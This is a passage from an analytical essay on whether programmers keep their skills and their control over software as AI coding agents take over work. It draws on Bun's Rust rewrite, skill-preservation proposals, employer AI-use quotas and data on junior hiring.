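The post suggests a different test, in which the project fails if the code keeps growing at an unreasonable and accelerating rate and succeeds if the team can go on maintaining it with Claude Code. This would show whether agents are good at maintaining software, but not whether people are losing control, because the thesis is mainly about what happens when AI does its job well. For the thesis's supporters, the worst outcome would be a Bun that works perfectly but that nobody there could change without a supplier's permission.

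### What would show that the team is losing control

The most direct evidence would come from asking Bun's developers to fix a few serious faults in the Rust code without agents, then repeating this each year with new faults of similar difficulty. If they got slower every year, or became unable to do it at all, that would be stronger evidence than a slow first attempt, which could simply reflect that the language is newer to them. The period when Fable was unavailable might already provide some evidence, but the team works for Fable's maker and may have kept its access, and it could presumably have used other models.

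It would also help to know what happens when the team disagrees with its agents. Since the rewrite, an automated system has been continuously feeding Bun unusual input and sending any bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix. People review the fixes, and by July there had been about 15, few enough to read carefully. Suppose there are 15 a day in two years. If the reviewers still reject some, and are right about as often as they are now, they are still in control. If they approve everything, it could mean either that the agents have stopped making mistakes or that the reviewers have stopped noticing them. Somebody could find out which by adding a few known faults to the queue without telling the reviewers.

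The last thing to look for is a decision that the team wants to reverse. The team could probably still return to Zig, since the final Zig version works and is only months old, but each new feature written only in Rust makes returning harder. Large technical decisions become harder to reverse even when people do all the work by hand, so difficulty alone wouldn't show that agents are different. The thesis would gain support if the developers regretted something the agents had built, had the time and money to replace it, and found that nobody understood it well enough to say what the replacement should do. Whether they had the time and money would depend partly on what their competitors were doing.

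## Can programmers keep their skills, and will they be free to?

Bun's developers are more likely to be able to fix its code by hand in five years if they spend some time doing so now. The proposals for keeping programmers' skills differ mainly in where the time for this practice comes from and who decides to spend it.

### Lessons from the agent's own work

*Agents That Teach*, by researchers at the consulting firm Accenture, proposes turning the agent's work into short lessons. Their prototype, SHIELD, adds a panel to the programmer's code editor and tracks what Claude Code does. Each time the agent changes the code, it records why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other AI agents search these records for ideas the programmer may not know. They check each idea against a map of what she has shown she understands, and drop those that are trivial or familiar.

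In the researchers' example, a programmer asks for a fix to a payment program that retries failed messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the program wait longer after each failure and adds a small random delay. SHIELD then asks her to explain the key idea in her own words. A good answer might be that longer waits give a struggling server time to recover, and random delays stop thousands of programs from retrying at once. If she knows only half of this, she gets a short lesson and another question to check that she has learned it.

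The programmer can answer whenever she likes, so SHIELD doesn't interrupt her, but she can also let the questions pile up. The researchers don't say how long the lessons take. If each took five minutes and she did four a day, she would spend 20 minutes a day on them. The researchers have shown SHIELD to colleagues, who liked it, but they still plan to study whether it helps programmers learn.

It seems better suited to learning new ideas than to keeping old skills. The map can start from code the programmer wrote herself, on the assumption that she knows whatever is in it. Someone who wrote retry code four years ago and has forgotten how it works would start marked as knowing it. Explaining a fix is also different from finding the bug, which the agent has already done.

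### Giving some work back to people

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that a system dividing jobs among AI agents and people could occasionally give a person a job that an agent would do more efficiently, just to maintain their skill. For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that. The AI might outline a solution at first, then help less as they improved. People who judge an agent's work might also have to give detailed reasons for their judgment, or list the ways the work could fail.

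Doing some tasks by hand could take substantial extra time, though the paper calls this "minor inefficiencies". Suppose a programmer has 20 tasks a week, each taking one hour with an agent or three by hand. If she does two by hand, her week's work takes 24 hours instead of 20. In the illustrative model, delegating 90% of tasks instead of all of them raises her eventual skill from 0 to 0.23 if supervising teaches her nothing. If supervising teaches her 30% as much as writing code, her skill rises only from 0.47 to 0.53.

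That is a small benefit for a fifth more time, so it matters which two tasks she gets. She would benefit most from a bug that nobody understands, because debugging is one of the skills she most needs to keep. Her employer would rather give her another web form, where slow work does little harm. Tomašev and his co-authors haven't tested the idea, and they don't say who would make the system prioritize her learning over the deadline.

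### Rules for yourself

Osmani's *Don't Outsource the Learning* (2026) recommends habits that require no new software. Before asking for a fix, the programmer writes two or three sentences about what she thinks is wrong. In an unfamiliar area, she asks for an explanation and the alternatives before asking for code. She criticizes the result as if a junior engineer had written it, and asks the model to teach her what it did. Sometimes she rebuilds a piece of its code from scratch. When the work is beyond her skills, she turns on a learning mode, in which the AI asks her questions and stops to let her write code.

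Some of these habits take a minute, while rebuilding code could take an afternoon. Osmani says he would rather ship 80% of what he could and learn everything he needed to. In the 20-task example, the programmer who does two tasks by hand would finish about 83% of her usual work in her usual hours, which is roughly the reduction Osmani would accept.

He argues from Shen and Tamkin's experiment that how people used the tool determined what they learned, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the participants chose how to use it. His advice to guess first has some separate support from a 2026 study he cites, in which people who had AI at the start of a task made worse decisions, even if they did the rest themselves. But nobody seems to have tested his six rules as a set.

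Osmani also admits that almost nobody uses learning modes for real production work. Many programmers are busy most of the time, so a rule they drop whenever they are busy won't do much to protect their skills.

### Hours without AI

Pilots don't have to rely on willpower in the same way, because regulators and airlines schedule some of their training. Osmani's *Skill Atrophy* compares programmers who let AI write everything with pilots who rely too heavily on autopilot. *Agents That Teach* mentions proposals in aviation and medicine for a minimum amount of unaided practice and for training in simulated scenarios.

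A software team could switch off its agents for half a day every two weeks, which would take up 5% of working time. Every few months, it could also give its engineers a copy of the payment system with a hidden fault and have them find the fault without AI. The exercise would train them for failures that the agents can't fix, and it would show the firm which engineers could handle them.

The case for scheduled practice rests largely on evidence from other professions. Casner's pilots had trouble with navigation, which they no longer practised. This suggests that a team should schedule practice in the skills it fears losing, but it doesn't show how many hours are enough. An engineer who spends her practice half-day on routine code might stay good at routine code and forget how to debug.

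Programmers need a manager's approval to work without agents for half a day. Osmani says managers and customers will only ask what a programmer shipped. Many programmers may therefore understand the remedies easily but find it hard to get permission for them.

### Why an employer might want less skill

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the Marxist economist Harry Braverman argued that employers have a reason to let skill disappear. A skilled worker who plans and carries out a job knows things her boss doesn't. He has to pay for that knowledge, and he may have to take her word for how long the job will take. In Braverman's account, managers therefore separate the planning from the doing. They move the workers' knowledge into procedures and machines, and leave most workers with tasks that many other people could learn, which makes the work cheaper. The work also becomes easier to control,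 because the workers no longer know more about it than their managers.

Deskilling here means that the job requires less skill. A programmer may be as good as ever, but her employer may no longer pay for what she knows.

In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport responds to Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who had described running five coding agents at once and moving between them. Newport argues that managing agents takes much less skill than writing elegant code, so software jobs would become fewer and worse paid. He thinks only the technology companies would clearly benefit, since programmers are one of their biggest expenses.

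He offers no figures on pay, and his argument fails if managing agents well is difficult. One of his readers said that anyone who thinks it's easy to specify software rigorously should try it for a couple of days. Anthropic's recent hiring supports the reader's point. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the company was hiring more very experienced people because the "returns on intuition" had grown (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*).

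Other evidence favours Newport. Anthropic analysed coding sessions with Claude and found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. They may have attempted easier tasks, and a program that passes its tests may later be impossible to maintain. But an accountant who can build her own invoicing tool no longer has to ask a programmer for it.

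Both could be true, and Braverman's theory allows for both. When managers separate planning from doing, a few people still have to plan, and they may become more valuable as everyone else becomes easier to replace.

### What coders used to be able to demand

Anil Dash, a writer who has helped build several companies that make tools for coders, argues in *Vibe Coding: Empowering and Imprisoning* (2025) that technology investors put billions into AI that writes code because they wanted coders to be weaker and cheaper. He writes that software engineers had recently been among the best-paid and most powerful workers in history, and that some had used that power to improve conditions for colleagues and push their employers to behave more responsibly.

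In *What do coders do after AI?*, Dash (2026) gives a plausible account of coders' former power, but his evidence about investors' motives is mostly timing. AI that writes code would attract investment even if every programmer were obedient, because software is expensive to make. Dash also points to more than half a million American tech layoffs since ChatGPT's release, but he acknowledges that plenty of companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs their owners already wanted.

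His argument doesn't depend on motives, though. He says coders have almost no history of organizing, and many see themselves as future founders and side with management. They got good pay and a say in decisions because they were hard to replace, and they built few institutions to protect them if that changed. He expects people who took up coding as a steady job and write standard business software to fare worst. Their employers could ask lower-paid product staff to give the same work to an AI, and learning another programming language wouldn't protect these programmers.

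### Orders to use the agent

Some programmers would like to practise coding, but their employers tell them to use AI instead. Feng, Yun and Wang interviewed 20 software engineers for *From Junior to Senior* (2026), and 16 said their companies actively encouraged AI use. A few had to use a particular tool regularly, while others couldn't use agents at all because of strict data rules. The researchers concluded that company policy largely determines whether a person or an agent writes the code, before the engineer's preferences are considered. They found the engineers through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so their numbers are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

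*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, which sells software and consulting. Of those surveyed, 52% said they used AI more than necessary in order to meet their company's expectations, and 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance. 37% worried they could lose their jobs if they didn't use it.

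Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) describes an internet company in Shenzhen that wanted AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and lowered the quarterly ratings of those who fell short. An employee said programmers posted screenshots in a company chat every day to complain that the system had counted their AI code as handwritten. An 80% quota lets a programmer write almost a fifth of her code by hand, which is more than the two tasks in 20 she might do for practice. But programmers who dispute individual passages to reach the quota probably don't feel free to write any code by hand for practice.

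People can also meet a quota without delegating more of their real work. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Thirty-one percent of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company halved the target, the number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Sales staff also sold 7% more. These employees weren't programmers, but a programmer could similarly meet a quota by sending an agent unnecessary queries while writing the code herself.

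Some employers are putting less pressure on staff to use AI. *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated…* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Amazon told its software engineers in October 2026 that not every task needs AI. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (Irish Times, 2026) connects the change to rising costs. An employer that relaxes its rules to save money may push AI use again when AI gets cheaper, since it never meant to give programmers time to practise.

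### Whose agent is it?

Employers often choose the supplier too. Seven of the 20 engineers whom Feng, Yun and Wang interviewed could use only tools their companies had approved. They couldn't switch to a rival's agent on their own, so competition among suppliers protects their employers more than it protects them.

Programmers may also have little choice in practice. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, reports 78% adoption of Claude Code but only 50% daily use. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when many people depend on a few underlying models, one failure can spread everywhere. When GitHub Copilot went down, a junior engineer in the interviews realized how reliant they had become.

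Dash doubts that the big AI companies would let people use their tools to build a product that seriously threatened those companies. He gives no example of this happening, but a programmer who can still write code herself wouldn't need the tools to build one.

### Why train for a job that may disappear?

Practice can stop even if nobody bans it. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which the expectation of automation is enough to make people and firms put their money into AI instead of training. The process reinforces itself, because having fewer skilled people makes AI more necessary.

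Suppose a firm would spend $60,000 of its senior engineers' time to train a beginner, and would gain $100,000 from her skills later if it still needed them. If the firm thinks there is an 80% chance it will need them, the expected gain is $80,000, so training her makes sense. If a new model lowers that estimate to 50%, the expected gain falls to $50,000 and the firm won't train her, even though no agent has taken over any of her work yet. A student choosing a degree might make a similar calculation.

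Training beginners to program would be a waste if agents really will do the work, just as training thousands of people to write machine code would be today. But firms could easily stop training too soon. A firm that trains nobody can still try to hire skilled people from firms that do, but this stops working once most firms try it. And if agents turn out to need human supervisors for another 20 years, firms will be short of people with 10 years' experience because they didn't hire enough beginners.

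### The people who need the practice most

Junior programmers are the best test of whether the remedies will reach anyone, because they have the most to learn and the least say over how they work. Feng, Yun and Wang gave ten engineers with no more than a year's experience half an hour to use Cursor to debug a web application that had three hidden bugs and showed no error messages. Some engineers relied heavily on the agent, and one said coding with agents was like "free-falling". Another stopped the agent when its changes started "spiraling", because the fix needed only three lines.

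The juniors rated their confidence in coding without AI at 3.9 out of 5 on average beforehand and 3.3 afterwards, and all three who had started at 5 gave a lower rating. A hard half-hour of debugging could lower anyone's confidence, and there was no group without AI, so the drop doesn't show that the agent made them worse at coding. Several also said they wouldn't have used AI if they had had much more time, which is more revealing because it means they knew another way to work but didn't have time for it.

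The researchers suggest that juniors write down and justify their most important prompts, and that senior engineers review these along with the code. This would add work mainly for the seniors, who already have more code to review than they used to. They may also be losing chances to teach. In interviews at Anthropic, one engineer said that junior colleagues asked them questions less often, now that people tend to ask Claude first.

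A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, called the problem facing junior engineers a "Catch-22". Engineers need experience to use AI well, but experienced engineers got theirs without AI doing the work for them, so it's unclear where new ones will come from. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, found the comment among 1,154 posts they collected in September 2025. They searched for discussions containing the phrase "AI slop", so they found many people who were fed up with AI.

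Programmers may still be able to learn while using agents, although the commenter is right that today's experts learned without them. A junior with a patient mentor, an agent that makes her guess before it answers, and a few bugs to solve alone might learn faster than her predecessors did, but only if someone hires her.

### Fewer first jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on hiring. It uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is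 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay changed little. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen distinguish textbook knowledge from knowledge gained through practice and mentoring. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practical knowledge. If AI caused this, it has made practical knowledge more valuable while making it harder to get a job in which to learn it.

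It is unclear whether AI caused the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show smaller gaps. The 19% figure covers other occupations too, and the gap remains when they leave out computer occupations. *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026) cites a fall of nearly 20% from the late-2022 peak for software developers in that age group.

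Seldo suggests that firms also avoid beginners because they no longer know how to recognize a good one. Coding interviews test for a job that hardly exists any more. He would have candidates talk to an AI that plays a customer, then use a second AI to build what the customer needs. If he is right, some of the missing beginner jobs could come back once firms learn to interview for them.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. But the company tripled in size and was hiring more technical staff than before. If its technical hiring also tripled, it would still be hiring about as many juniors each year. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports, though, that in April 2026 about a fifth of Anthropic's software managers and a third of its machine-learning managers said they had hired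 fewer people because of AI. They were describing work that AI already did, so the figures are better evidence that AI is replacing people than that the company is investing less in them because of what it expects AI to do later.

### Reasons for doubt about the jobs crisis

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers, according to Fortune (2026). The payroll figures also show no widespread loss of jobs. But his comparison may miss the people who are struggling most, because a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't usually count as an unemployed programmer.

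American listings for software jobs were up 15% in October 2026, but senior and AI-related roles led the recovery, according to Tech Times' *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that advertisements for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. Some of the fall was not caused by agents. Software listings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026).

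They put unemployment among recent computing graduates at about 7.1%, partly because so many students enrolled during the boom. Universities told them that most graduates eventually find work, increasingly at small businesses that want help with AI. One graduate, Jack Zemke, sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him as its AI "evangelist". A job like that might teach him a lot about what customers need, but perhaps less about debugging than a junior job working with experienced engineers would.

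### One person instead of a firm

The most hopeful argument is that a programmer with agents may not need an employer. If she can build alone what once took a company, she can leave a bad job, and an employer who wants her has to offer something better. She could also decide for herself how to practice her skills.

Dash is a small-scale example. He no longer codes regularly, and his skills had fallen behind. Now that AI can handle routine code and syntax he has forgotten, he can again finish projects on nights and weekends. He wants more coders to use the tools this way and to build things independently of the companies laying off their colleagues.

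In a report on its own workforce, Anthropic imagines solo founders who direct large numbers of agents and earn billions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). This is speculation by a company that sells such agents and was about to go public. Early-stage start-ups did hire 7% more engineers, according to a report by the investment firm SignalFire that Northeastern University describes, but their entry-level hiring had fallen about 76% since 2019.

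If a programmer can use agents to build an invoicing product alone in a month, so can her competitors, and some of her customers can build their own. She would then need something the agents don't supply, such as knowledge of an industry, customers who trust her or enough money to keep going until sales come in. She would also still be renting her agents. More people would have power over software, but it would be harder for any of them to earn a living from it.

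### As good as ever, and easier to replace

A programmer can keep her skills and still lose much of her bargaining power. Suppose she guesses the answer before asking an AI, debugs without AI every other Friday and passes every test her colleagues set. Her employer then finds that two people with agents can do the work of her team of eight. She may keep her job, but if she asks for a raise or refuses to build something she thinks is wrong, her manager can turn to the six people the team no longer needs.

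A programmer's pay could also rise while her skill at coding without AI declines, if firms train so few beginners that people who can judge an agent's work become scarce. One developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues planned to profit from that scarcity by staying skilled and charging "a good price" to clean up after AI.

Practice therefore protects bargaining power only if employers need what the programmer has practised. Anthropic still seems to need human attention. Wilmers and colleagues report that in August 2026 agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. When so much depends on a few people's judgment, they could cause serious trouble by withholding it, perhaps more than a large team of coders once could. They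 would lose that leverage if agents became good enough to review each other's work.

Other protections don't depend on skill. Dash notes that programmers have rarely organized, but they could do so and bargain for practice time along with pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage as AI alternatives become available, which is a reason to negotiate sooner. Anthropic's report proposes that technology companies give workers shares, so that they benefit from AI even if their labour becomes less valuable. Shares could make up for lost wages, but a small shareholder has little say in what the company builds or whether she gets time to debug by hand.
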